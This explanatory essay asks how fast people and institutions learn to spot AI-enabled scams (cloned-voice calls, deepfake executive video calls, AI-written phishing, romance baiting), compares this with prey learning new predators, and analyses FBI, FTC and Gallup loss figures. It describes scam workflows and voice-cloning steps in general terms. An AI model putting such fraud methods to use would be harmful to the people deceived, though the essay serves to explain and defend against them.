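# How quickly people and institutions learn to recognize new AI-enabled scams

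## What are AI-enabled scams, and what counts as learning to recognize them?

An AI-enabled scam is a fraud in which artificial intelligence produces the voice, image, video or text that deceives the victim. In a scam, unlike a theft, victims hand over the money themselves. *ScamGPT* (Swartz, Marwick and Larson, 2025), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, defines a scam as fraud that tricks a person into "willingly sending money or sharing personal information". Most of the tools, such as voice-cloning programs, face-swapping software and language models (the systems behind chatbots), also have lawful uses, but criminals quickly began using them for fraud.

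Most of these scams are old frauds with a new component, which affects how fast people can learn to recognize them. AI removes flaws such as clumsy grammar or a voice that isn't quite right, so people who relied on those signs have to learn new ones. Those who recognize the fraud by its structure, such as how the scammer asks to be paid, are better off. The US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), tells people to be wary of any caller who wants a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or the numbers off a gift card, which would have been equally good advice before voice cloning existed.

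### Four methods

The cloned-voice call grew out of the grandparent scam, in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild who has wrecked the car, is in jail and needs money at once. AI lets the caller sound like the real grandchild. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual process: one component condenses the recording into a numerical description of the speaker, another combines that description with typed text to work out how the words should sound, and a third turns the result into audio. Recent systems need only a few seconds of speech, which a scammer can take from the grandchild's online posts. The method is also cheap enough to use for small sums. Swartz and colleagues mention a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice for the hostage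 and brought in $750.

Faked executive video calls build on business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to make a company send or redirect a payment. An employee who doubted such an email used to be able to check by asking to see or hear the boss. Criminals can now fake that check with deepfakes, which are audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. At the British design firm Arup, an employee distrusted an email until a fake video call reassured him, and he then sent about $25 million. AI makes the impersonation much more convincing but does less to reduce the work involved, since the criminals still have to research one company and its staff.

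Phishing is a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click, log in, pay or reveal information, and spear phishing uses facts about one recipient to tailor the message to them. Language models make these messages more fluent. In a 2024 warning quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *Scamplified* (2025), the FBI said that generative tools "can correct for human errors that might otherwise serve as warning signs". Language models also make personalization cheaper. Fraudsters once had to choose between sending a generic message to millions and carefully researching one rich target. In UVA Today's *Q&A*, Swartz explains that operations that used to need teams of researchers are now cheap enough to run against ordinary people.

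Romance baiting combines a romance scam with investment fraud. The scammer builds trust over weeks of conversation, then steers the victim to a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They divide the work into a "hook" (mass messages to find promising targets), a "line" (the weeks of friendly or romantic chat) and a "sinker" (the push to invest). In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line, which consist largely of scripted typing. A language model could do much of that typing, in many languages and with many victims at once.

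The phrase "automated romance baiting" may overstate how far automation has gone. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish drafts, translate and suggest replies. None described a scam that ran entirely without people. The main obstacle was price, because trafficked workers still cost less than paid access to the models. A message that a worker drafts and ChatGPT rewrites still counts as AI-enabled, because the victim reads the model's words.

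### Who has to learn, and what

Four groups learn to recognize AI-enabled scams: individuals, companies, banks, and the platforms and phone networks that carry the first contact. Companies learn by changing how they approve payments. Banks learn to pick out suspicious transfers without hearing the phone calls that led to them. Platforms (social networks, dating sites, messaging services) and phone networks can block the first contact, but the conversation may soon move where they can't see it. Gressel and colleagues found that romance-baiting crews move promising targets to encrypted apps early on, partly to escape the platforms' safeguards.

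"Learning" can mean noticing a scam, responding well to it, or losing less money, and progress on one need not bring progress on the others. Noticing means judging that a voice is cloned or an email is phishing. Responding well means stopping the fraud, for example by hanging up or refusing to pay. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) used an online experiment to test separately whether people could identify phishing emails and how they chose to handle them. Performance differed between the two tasks. Participants behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because their ability to detect phishing was limited.

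People can sometimes respond well to a scam without detecting it, though. For cloned-voice calls, the FTC advises "Don't trust the voice" and tells people to call the relative back on a number they already know is theirs. A grandmother who does this is as safe as an audio engineer, even if she can't tell the clone from her grandson. Conversely, a person can suspect something is wrong and then accept false reassurance.

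Losses can fall even when victims neither notice a scam nor respond to it in time. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes home buyers who wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. They discovered the fraud only afterwards, but the full amount was still in the receiving account when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it. The same report covers Operation Level Up, in which agents contact people they have identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. Of the 3,780 people they notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed, so any further losses those people avoided were due to someone else noticing the fraud.

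### Dating adaptation

To say how quickly anyone adapts, one needs dates. For any scam method there are four worth looking for:

- the first known case;
- the first official warning;
- the first control in place, meaning a rule, procedure or technical block aimed at the method, such as a compulsory call back before a large payment;
- the first measured fall in successes per attempt.

Adaptation lag is the time from the first known use of a method to a measured fall in how often it succeeds, which are the first and last items on the list. Warnings and controls come in between, and they show that an institution has noticed the scam or acted against it, but not that the scam works less often.

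The dates of a scam's first use and of the first official warning are often rough. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 fraud in which a cloned voice, posing as the chief executive of a parent company, led a UK energy firm to transfer $243,000. The FTC warned about cloned relatives about four years later, in March 2023, but its warning was for families rather than companies, and another agency may well have issued one earlier. For written scams, even the date of first use is doubtful, because a well-written email doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote it. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that language models became the central writing tool in scam compounds in 2024, the same year the FBI warned about generative tools. The first use probably went unrecorded for some time, so the authorities likely took longer to react than the few months these dates suggest.

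Almost nobody observes the date when successes per attempt fall. Successes leave a trace in complaints and bank records, although victims often cannot tell that the scammer used AI, and the FBI began to count AI-related complaints only in 2025. Most attempts go unrecorded, because someone who hangs up on a clone of his daughter's voice has usually lost nothing and may not report the call.

Totals can mislead badly if the number of attempts is unknown. In an invented example, scammers make 1,000 cloned-voice calls in one year and 20 succeed, and two years later they make 10,000 calls and 100 succeed. The success rate has halved, from 2% to 1%, so people have adapted, yet there are five times as many victims. This pattern is plausible because automation lowers the cost of each call. Success rates can also mislead, because scammers choose whom to pursue. The compound workers in the Gressel interviews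 drop sceptical or slow-to-reply contacts early, so a steady success rate among those who remain could hide growing resistance in the wider population.

Experiments can supply the missing count of attempts, including those that fail. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a person and with a language model posing as one. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of the volunteers complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's. Because the researchers knew about every request, repeating the trial in later years could reveal a fall in compliance. Outside the laboratory, scammers are probably best placed to keep such a count, since they work to strict quotas.

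For most methods, the best available figure for the lag is a lower bound. If nobody has measured a fall for voice cloning by the end of 2026, its lag will be about seven years so far. Some of that time may reflect poor measurement, since people could have become harder to fool without anyone recording it.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Even when researchers count everything, a rise in the number of fakes people catch does not prove that they have become better at telling fakes from genuine items. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, distinguishes these two changes, starting from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person judges fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the person judges fake.

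Imagine a listener, Anna, who hears 50 cloned voices and 50 genuine ones. She calls 25 of the clones fake, a hit rate of 50%, and 8 of the genuine voices, a false alarm rate of 16%. The theory supposes that every voice gives her some amount of evidence of fakery, more for clones on average but with a lot of overlap, and that she says "fake" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the clones and the genuine voices lie on her scale of evidence, measured in units of their spread. The response criterion, written c, is where she puts the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, which assume that both kinds of item have the same spread:

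d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is roughly 1, and z(0.16) is roughly −1. Anna's d′ is therefore 0.99 and her c is +0.50. A positive c means she is reluctant to say "fake".

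Now Anna watches an alarming news item about voice cloning and takes the test again. The table shows three possible results.

| Anna's state | Clones judged fake | Genuine voices judged fake | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news item | 25 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 67% | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| More suspicious | 42 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 67% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Better at telling them apart | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
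| Distrusts everything | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 0.00 | −2.33 |

The suspicious Anna catches 17 more clones than before but has learned nothing about voices. She has only moved her threshold, so she also raises 17 more false alarms. If she distrusts everything, she catches every clone, but her sensitivity is zero. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, so the last row uses a standard correction described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which adds one half to the count of "fake" answers and one to the number of items.) A test without genuine items could not distinguish the suspicious Anna from the one who had really improved.

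*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reviews experiments on a popular online game that teaches players the tricks behind fake news. Early evaluations were favourable because players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. A later re-analysis separated sensitivity from bias and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more distrustful of news in general without getting better at telling true from false. One of the exceptions was a sizeable gain among Indian participants, which disappeared when Seabrooke and colleagues tested 150 Indians and swapped the sets of headlines between the before and after tests. Training on deepfake faces can have a similar effect. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), general lessons made people worse at recognizing real photographs in the tests for some image generators.

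Suspicion still has some value. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, compared ways to reduce phishing risk and concluded that shifting people's response bias brings a greater net benefit than raising their sensitivity. Whether that holds for other scams depends on how rare the fakes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose Anna's family makes 300 genuine calls to her in a year and a scammer makes one. Her new suspicion raises the chance of catching the scammer from 50% to 84%, but it also raises the number of genuine calls she doubts from 48 to 150. She may accept that to protect her savings if doubting a call means ringing back for a minute, but probably not if it means hanging up on a grandson who really is in jail.

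## How do animals learn to recognize a predator they have never met?

Ecologists have long studied a similar problem, and they have better records than fraud investigators do. When settlers bring cats to a continent, or wolves return to a valley after a century away, the local animals face a predator that neither they nor their parents have encountered. Researchers often know roughly when the predator arrived, and they can count the animals it kills and, in some studies, its failed attacks.

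Prey naïveté is the failure of prey to recognize, or respond well to, a predator that is new to them. Many ecologists think it explains much of the damage that introduced predators do. *Novel predators emit novel cues* cites a finding that alien predators have twice the impact on native prey that native predators do, and naïveté is the usual explanation. A rival explanation is that introduced predators are often very numerous. Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, accept that numbers matter but doubt that they explain all of the damage. At one site in inland Australia, a few cats were enough to ruin a large reintroduction of native mammals, even though managers were controlling cats intensively.

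An animal can lack experience of a predator in two ways. A crayfish raised on a farm has never met a bass, though its ancestors did. Ecologists call this ontogenetic naïveté, because ontogeny is an individual's development. An Australian marsupial facing a cat has evolutionary naïveté, because its species had no contact with cats until Europeans brought them. Moseby and colleagues expect ontogenetic naïveté to be much easier to overcome.

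### Three levels of naïveté

In 2007 the ecologists Banks and Dickman proposed that prey can be naive about a new predator at three levels. At level 1, prey do not recognize it as a predator. At level 2, they recognize it but respond badly. At level 3, they recognize it and respond properly but are, in West's (2017) words, "simply outgunned" by a better hunter.

*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* describes a food chain with examples of the first two levels. Native clams showed no sign of recognizing a recently arrived Asian shore crab as a predator (level 1). The crab recognized a native predator but defended itself ineffectively against it (level 2). When the researchers tied crabs in place in the field for 24 hours, predators ate all of the Asian shore crabs but only one crab from each of two longer-established species.

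The foxes of California's Channel Islands come closest to level 3. Golden eagles colonized Santa Cruz Island in 1994, and within ten years the fox population had fallen by 95%. In *Possible contemporary evolution in an endangered species, the Santa Cruz Island fox*, Swarts, Crooks and colleagues found that the foxes' daytime activity was 37% lower in 2003–2007 than in 1992, which makes sense because golden eagles hunt by day. This change was not enough to prevent the collapse. A golden eagle has four times the body mass of an island fox, according to the US National Park Service's *The Decline of the Island Fox*, and the foxes still went out during the day, though less often.

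The foxes recovered after people caught 44 eagles and moved them to the mainland. The National Park Service's *Endangered Island Fox* puts the Santa Cruz population at fewer than 70 in 2000 and more than 1,000 about a decade later. On neighbouring Santa Rosa, eagles were still hunting and killed 11 radio-collared foxes in a single spring. Perhaps the foxes would eventually have become nocturnal enough to survive, but they were already close to dying out.

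### What experience is worth

*Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* (Martin, 2014) compared crayfish that had grown up with predators to crayfish that had grown up without them. Crayfish farmers in Louisiana drain their ponds and filter the water, which keeps fish out, so a farmed crayfish never meets a largemouth bass. Martin placed farmed and wild crayfish one at a time in small tanks and added either water from a tank where a bass had lived or plain water as a control. With the smell of bass in the water, the wild crayfish spent about 80% of the ten-minute trial hiding in a piece of plastic pipe. In a separate test, they also moved much less. The farmed crayfish behaved much as they did in plain water.

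Martin then tied 25 farmed and 25 wild crayfish along the shores of five lakes. After 24 hours, about 15% of the farmed crayfish and 45% of the wild ones were still alive. Predators had taken about 85% of the farmed crayfish and 55% of the wild ones, or roughly one and a half times as many farmed as wild. The paper's abstract describes this as a threefold increase in predation, but the threefold difference was in survival.

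Experience may not explain all of that gap. Farmed and wild crayfish can also differ in diet and health, as Martin points out, and nobody knows how many generations the farmed ones had spent away from the wild. The lakes also held birds, mammals and other fish, so the wild crayfish probably drew on experience with several predators. Still, the tank results fit the idea that crayfish have to learn what a bass smells like, even though the two species have lived together for a very long time.

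### Learning from one bad encounter

Animals can learn to recognize a new predator very quickly. According to *Predator metamorphosis and its consequence for prey risk assessment* (Thapa, Crane and colleagues, 2024), surviving a single attack is often enough, as is seeing or smelling an attack on another animal. Many fish and amphibians have chemicals in their skin, called alarm cues, that escape only when the animal is injured. A fish that smells these cues takes cover and learns to fear whatever unfamiliar animal it sees or smells at the same time.

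In *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators*, Chivers, Al-Batati and colleagues (2012) used this reaction to teach minnows from a pond without trout about trout. The researchers lifted a barrier so that a minnow could see a trout in the next tank, squirted minnow skin extract into the minnow's tank, and put the barrier back after one minute. A day later, the sight of a trout alone made the minnows swim less and spend more time under shelter.

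Prey can also learn from experienced companions. *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* (Ross, Letnic and colleagues, 2019) cites an American project in which adult prairie dogs that knew about predators helped train naive young ones. The young survived as well as wild-raised prairie dogs, and much better than young trained without an adult.

In the most detailed field experiment on learning by watching, the learners were instead predators judging prey. Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues (2021), in *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure*, offered wild blue tits and great tits in a wood near Cambridge almond flakes in two colours, one bad-tasting and one fine. Electronic tags on 191 birds recorded every visit to the feeders. Within eight days, fewer than one visit in ten was to the bad almonds, and the same happened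 in each of three rounds with new pairs of colours.

The tags also showed which birds usually fed together, so the researchers estimated how often each bird had seen a companion eat a bad almond. Birds that had probably seen this more often were less likely to try the bad colour themselves. Watching others eat good almonds had a weaker and less consistent effect. A bird that has just eaten something nasty shakes its head and wipes its beak, which other birds may notice more easily than its reaction to good food.

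Thompson and Portugal (2025), in *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, put out 2,400 pastry caterpillars for birds on a university campus. Half were green and half were black with yellow stripes. For the first 11 sessions, all of them tasted fine, and birds attacked both kinds more and more often. For the next 11, the striped ones contained bitter quinine. Attacks on the green caterpillars kept rising, while those on the striped ones levelled off.

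A tit that picks the wrong almond gets a bad taste and can try again a minute later, but a small marsupial that misjudges a cat may be killed. The eight days are therefore a poor guide to how fast prey learn about predators.

### Recognizing a new predator by its likeness to an old one

An animal that already knows one predator may not need to learn the next from scratch. Chivers and colleagues describe an experiment in which tammar wallabies trained to fear foxes also came to fear cats, but not goats. Foxes and cats presumably share some feature that goats lack, perhaps forward-facing eyes. Minnows that had learned about brook trout also hid from rainbow trout, but not from yellow perch, which look quite different. The minnows generalized much less well in cloudy water.

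Ecologists have two main hypotheses about when this kind of transfer should happen. Under the predator archetype hypothesis, prey respond to a new predator if it resembles a familiar one in some key way. Blumstein's multipredator hypothesis is that prey with several predators evolve their defences as a package, so an animal that still faces some predators should stay able to recognize others, including ones that have died out. Prey that live with no predators can lose the whole package. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites a case in which this loss took only 130 years.

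Prey fail to generalize when the feature they use to recognize a predator changes. Thapa and colleagues trained tadpoles to fear the smell of a predator at one stage of its life, then tested them on its smell at the other stage. Tadpoles trained on either stage of a diving beetle also feared the other, but those trained on tiger salamanders did not generalize in either direction. Tadpoles that had learned to fear a young salamander reacted to the smell of an adult no more than untrained tadpoles did. This surprised the researchers, since the beetle's body changes more drastically as it matures. They call the salamander's change a "predator identity reset", because tadpoles respond to the adult as if it were a new predator.

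### False alarms, and learning what is safe

An animal that learns from a single scare will sometimes learn the wrong thing. If a harmless fish swims past just as a minnow smells injured skin, the minnow may hide from that fish for some time afterwards, and it doesn't eat while it hides. Chivers and colleagues call such efficient learning "somewhat paradoxical" for this reason, and argue that prey must also have ways of learning what is safe.

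One of these is latent inhibition. When an animal repeatedly meets something and nothing bad happens, it learns to treat that thing as harmless and then has trouble learning that it is dangerous. In one experiment that Chivers and colleagues describe, crayfish smelled goldfish for two hours a day on three days, and afterwards failed to learn that goldfish were dangerous. In their own experiment, some minnows spent an hour twice a day for three days watching a brook trout that couldn't reach them. The one-minute lesson with skin extract then worked much less well on those minnows. The effect extended to rainbow trout but not to perch.

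Prey can mistakenly learn that a predator is safe if it happens to be harmless at first. Damselfish in another experiment overcame this mistake, but only after several frightening experiences instead of one.

Harmless exposure doesn't always calm prey, however. Burnett, Ohnstad and colleagues (2026), in *Olfactory Cues in the Odour Plume of Predatory Fish Reduce Foraging*, kept green crabs for at least a week in water flowing from a tank of sea bream, a fish that eats them. They expected the crabs to get used to the smell. Of 40 crabs from clean water, 22 went to food when there was no smell of bream and 12 when there was. Of 40 that had been living in the smell, only 7 went to the food and 23 buried themselves. These crabs missed meals even though no fish had touched them. The difference from the minnows may be that green crabs already know sea bream as a predator, whereas trout were new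 to the minnows.

Some animals can guard against predators without giving up much. *Housework or vigilance?* found that bilbies, which are burrowing Australian marsupials, kept using their burrows after feral cats had visited, but for about five days spent less time on upkeep, which is noisy and distracting. Elk and bison seem to be good at telling sounds apart. Live Science reported that when the biologist Joel Berger played them recordings of howler monkeys, which sound rather like wolves, they largely ignored the calls. This low false alarm rate held even among animals that wolves were actively hunting.

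### One lifetime or many generations

Moose around Yellowstone National Park and in parts of Scandinavia had lived for 50 to 130 years without dangerous predators before bears and wolves came back. For *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* (2001), Berger, Swenson and Persson played wolf howls to moose and exposed them to the scents of wolves and bears. According to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (2001), moose in areas without predators were six times less likely to recognize these cues than moose in Alaska, where the predators had never left. In Scandinavia, the returning bears killed naive adult moose at unusually high rates.

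Near Yellowstone, moose mothers that had lost calves became five times more sensitive to wolf calls. Berger and colleagues concluded that moose adjust within a single generation and that fears of local extinction were unwarranted.

*Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation* reports a less encouraging result. Wolves in Scandinavia succeeded more often when hunting moose than wolves in North America did, and their success showed no sign of declining even in territories they had held for up to 21 years. Hunting success is the ecological equivalent of a scammer's successes per attempt, so by the measure used here for scams, the moose have an adaptation lag of more than two decades. The paper suggests that Scandinavian moose have faced different pressures, including heavy hunting by people.

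Both results can be right. Berger's figure comes from mothers that had lost calves, and most moose in a wolf territory may never have had that experience. Also, a moose that reacts to a howl may still fail to escape a wolf.

A population can become warier through natural selection, without any animal learning anything, if predators eat the careless animals first and the survivors pass on their caution. Moseby and colleagues proposed using both selection and learning to prepare threatened marsupials for life with cats. They suggested putting a few sterilized, radio-collared predators into a fenced reserve, monitoring the prey's death rate, and removing the predators if the prey seemed likely to die out. They would leave a neighbouring population untouched as insurance.

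They had two complaints about the existing training. Trainers had mostly used substitutes such as water pistols, rubber bands and stuffed animals on wheels, which may not frighten an animal the way a real attack does. And most projects had checked whether the animals behaved differently before release, but not whether they lived longer afterwards. In one of the few projects that did check survival, training helped houbara bustards, large ground birds from Saudi Arabia, survive only when it used a live fox.

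The plan has an ethical drawback, because some animals from a threatened species will die and the population will lose some genetic diversity. Moseby and colleagues answer that most naive animals die anyway when released among cats.

Ross and colleagues compared bilbies that had lived with a small number of cats for two years with bilbies that had lived with none. They moved animals from both groups to a paddock with more cats and radio-tracked 42 of the bilbies for up to 40 days. The bilbies that had lived with cats were more likely to survive. Some of them had probably learned, but cats may also have eaten the most naive members of that group before the move, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

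Burrowing bettongs, another small marsupial, also changed. After 18 months with cats, they fled sooner and approached food more slowly than bettongs without cats, according to Arid Recovery, the reserve where both trials took place. Bettongs from the two groups then shared a paddock with no cats. Some differences were still there seven months later, when testing stopped, though others had never appeared (Moseby 2024). In Scimex's *Back from the brink*, Moseby says the bettongs had also undergone natural selection for certain physical traits.

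It is still uncertain whether such animals can live in the open. As of 2024, every attempt to establish bettongs outside predator-proof fences had failed. UNSW (2025) reports that bilbies and western quolls are now breeding in a less protected "Wild Training Zone" in Sturt National Park, but the same team has reduced cat numbers there to their lowest level yet, which could explain the success by itself.

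Some prey do seem to cope when given much longer. *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues* (Webster, Massaro and colleagues, 2018) describes tests on skinks and geckos caught in a part of Australia that has had cats since the mid-1800s and foxes since the early 1900s. The researchers put each lizard in a Y-shaped maze with insects at the end of both arms and sprayed one arm with a scent made from droppings. Skinks took at least one insect in 46% of the control arms but in only 10% of the predator-scented arms. Geckos did so in 75% and 40%. Kangaroo scent had no clear effect, and the lizards did not clearly distinguish the introduced predators from native ones.

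The experiment shows only that the lizards took at most 150 years to recognize cats, because nobody tested their ancestors when the first cats arrived. The lizards may have evolved a response, learned one, or always been wary of anything that smells like a meat-eater. Not all local reptiles respond to introduced predators. Webster and colleagues cite work on Murray River turtles, which changed where they nested when they smelled a native quoll but not when they smelled an introduced fox.

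Prey can therefore take anywhere from one minute, in the case of a minnow, to thousands of years to come to recognize a new predator. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that Pacific island skinks respond to the smell of a rat their species has known for millennia but not to the smells of ship rats or cats. Some prey disappear from an area before they learn. Twining, Lawton and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*, followed the return of the pine marten, a native predator, to Ireland. By 2019, introduced grey squirrels had vanished from 85% of the map squares they shared with martens in 2007, while native red squirrels, which evolved alongside martens, had spread.

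The fastest figures mostly describe recognition in animals that researchers trained or that had just suffered a loss, while the slow ones tend to describe whole populations, or deaths. Survivorship bias also makes the record look better than it is, because researchers testing for wariness after a century can only test the species that survived.

### From prey to scam targets

The first two levels of naïveté correspond well to failing to notice a scam and failing to respond well to it. The Arup employee who distrusted an email but then accepted a fake video call was at level 2, because he sensed danger but chose a defence that the criminals could beat. Level 3 fits less well. An outmatched fox dies whatever it does, but a scammer needs the victim's cooperation, so someone who refuses to pay has usually escaped, however good the fake was.

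Generalizing should help people for the same reason it helps wallabies, provided people attend to something the attacker can't easily change. A cloned voice, like the salamander's smell, can be entirely new next time. The demand for gift cards or a wire transfer is harder to change, like a predator's forward-facing eyes. Romance baiting is fairly similar to latent inhibition, because weeks of pleasant conversation teach the victim that the scammer is safe. One warning after that may do as little as one lesson did for the minnows that had watched a harmless trout.

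Thompson and Portugal cite evidence that birds learn a warning pattern more slowly when they seldom meet it, and can stop avoiding it if they meet it too rarely. Rarity probably slows people's learning too, and most people have received few cloned-voice calls, if any.

In other ways people are much better placed than prey. Scam victims usually survive, so they resemble the tits more than the bilbies, although losing one's savings does far more harm than tasting a bitter almond. They can describe what happened to people who were not there, whereas a minnow has to be close enough to smell the injury. People can also write rules that protect those who have learned nothing, such as a bank's delay on large transfers to new accounts, which bettongs cannot do for each other. Selection, however, contributes very little, because fraud does not remove trusting people from the population as cats remove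 careless bilbies.

Scammers also change their methods faster than predators do. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* rests on the premise that no predator can stay new forever. This is reasonable for cats, because their scent stays the same from year to year and any better ways of hunting would take many generations to evolve. Scammers rewrite scripts that stop working, and can do it in an afternoon. They also copy what their targets trust, so a grandmother who learns to fear a clone of her grandson's voice may start to doubt her grandson as well. Prey that survive long enough can eventually learn to recognize a predator that stays the same, but people may have only just learned to recognize one lure when the next arrives.

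## What do fraud losses show about the speed of adaptation?

If people and institutions were adapting quickly to AI-enabled scams, scammers might take less money. Several organizations publish yearly totals of losses, and most are still rising. These totals don't show whether people are learning, because losses can rise for other reasons and can fall without anyone having learned anything.

### AI-related losses in the United States

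People and businesses reported losing nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's annual report, published in April 2026. This was 26% more than in 2024. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The table lists the FBI's figures for six types of crime, with the averages and shares calculated from them.

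| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average per complaint | Share of all reported losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 | 1.0% |
| Tech support scams | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 | 2.0% |
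| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | 2.4% |

Family distress calls with cloned voices get a lot of publicity but account for very little of the AI-related losses. The FBI reports just over $5 million in losses to distress scams, but doesn't make clear whether that includes calls without a cloned voice. Even if all of those scams involved AI, they would make up less than 1% of the AI-related total.

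One likely reason is that the caller has little time. The scam ends once the victim reaches the real grandchild, perhaps within an hour, whereas an investment scammer can keep a victim paying for months. At the average loss in the table, 35 investment victims lose as much as everyone who reported a distress scam combined. Some distress scam victims also won't mention AI in their reports, because a sobbing stranger on a bad line can sound like a grandchild without it, and few people record their calls. Families may have become good at resisting these calls, but the $5 million figure can't show whether they have, because the FBI doesn't know how many people received a call and hung up.

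The other AI figures are also hard to interpret, because the FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it mentions AI. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" would presumably count, even if a person typed every message. A complaint from someone who chatted for weeks with a language model without realizing it would not be labeled AI-related.

The missed cases probably involve far more money than the wrongly included ones. The more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud as a whole doesn't by itself show that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved, as the FBI claims, because some of those scams may not have used AI at all. Better evidence comes from scam-compound insiders, who described daily use of ChatGPT to Gressel and colleagues. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI says that criminal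 groups in Southeast Asia commit most of it. If language models wrote some of the messages in cases making up even a quarter of those losses, AI-enabled losses from this one crime would be about $1.8 billion, twice the official figure for AI-enabled losses from all crimes.

Victims who realize they were cheated may still never learn that AI was involved. Those who paid into a fake investment often discover the fraud when they try to withdraw their money, but they don't learn from this who or what wrote the messages.

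This makes the AI total hard to use as a measure of adaptation. As the public learns more about AI-enabled scams, more victims will mention AI in their complaints, and the total will rise even if scammers use AI no more than before. There is only one year of data so far, which is too little to show a trend.

### Unreported losses

The FTC runs another large database of complaints. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC told Congress that consumers had reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. The FBI passes complaints to the same database, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

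Both agencies rely on people to file complaints. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) instead surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 US adults about whether a scammer had deceived them into losing money in 2025. It found that 5.8% had personally lost money, an average of $4,371 each. Multiplying these figures by the adult population of 267 million gives about $68 billion. The estimate is rough because a few very large losses dominate the average, and its 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup also asked only about each household's most costly scam, so the estimate leaves out any others.

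Gallup asked respondents about several features of the scam, and 12% said it included AI or a deepfake. Respondents judged this for themselves, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI difficult to detect. Only 472 respondents described a scam in their household, so the 12% represents fewer than 60 people. It is still about five times the share of FBI complaints that mention AI. People are probably more likely to mention AI when asked about it, although the FBI's complaints also cover crimes, such as data breaches, that Gallup left out.

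Victims in Gallup's survey reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, though they told someone, most often a bank, about 79%. They reported 3% of scams costing under $125 to federal agencies, compared with 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. A fake distress call that asks for a few hundred dollars is therefore more likely to be missing from the official figures than an investment scam that empties a retirement account.

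Estimates of total fraud losses depend heavily on assumptions about victims who don't report them. The FTC cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. It estimates that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Older adults reported losing $2.4 billion that year. The FTC's estimates of their total losses ranged from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*.

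The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's data to estimate losses of $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have assumed that AI-related scams go unreported at the same rate as other crimes. That assumption doesn't account for people who report a scam without knowing that AI was involved.

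There are good reasons to doubt that the same share of fraud losses goes unreported every year, so the trend in reported losses may not match the trend in actual losses. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that the agency added 70 data sources to its complaints database in 2025, which could raise the total even if fraud stayed the same. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36% overall, but those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A change in how people filled in the form or how the FBI sorted the answers is more likely than a change that large in phishing itself.

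### Attempts, success rate and average loss

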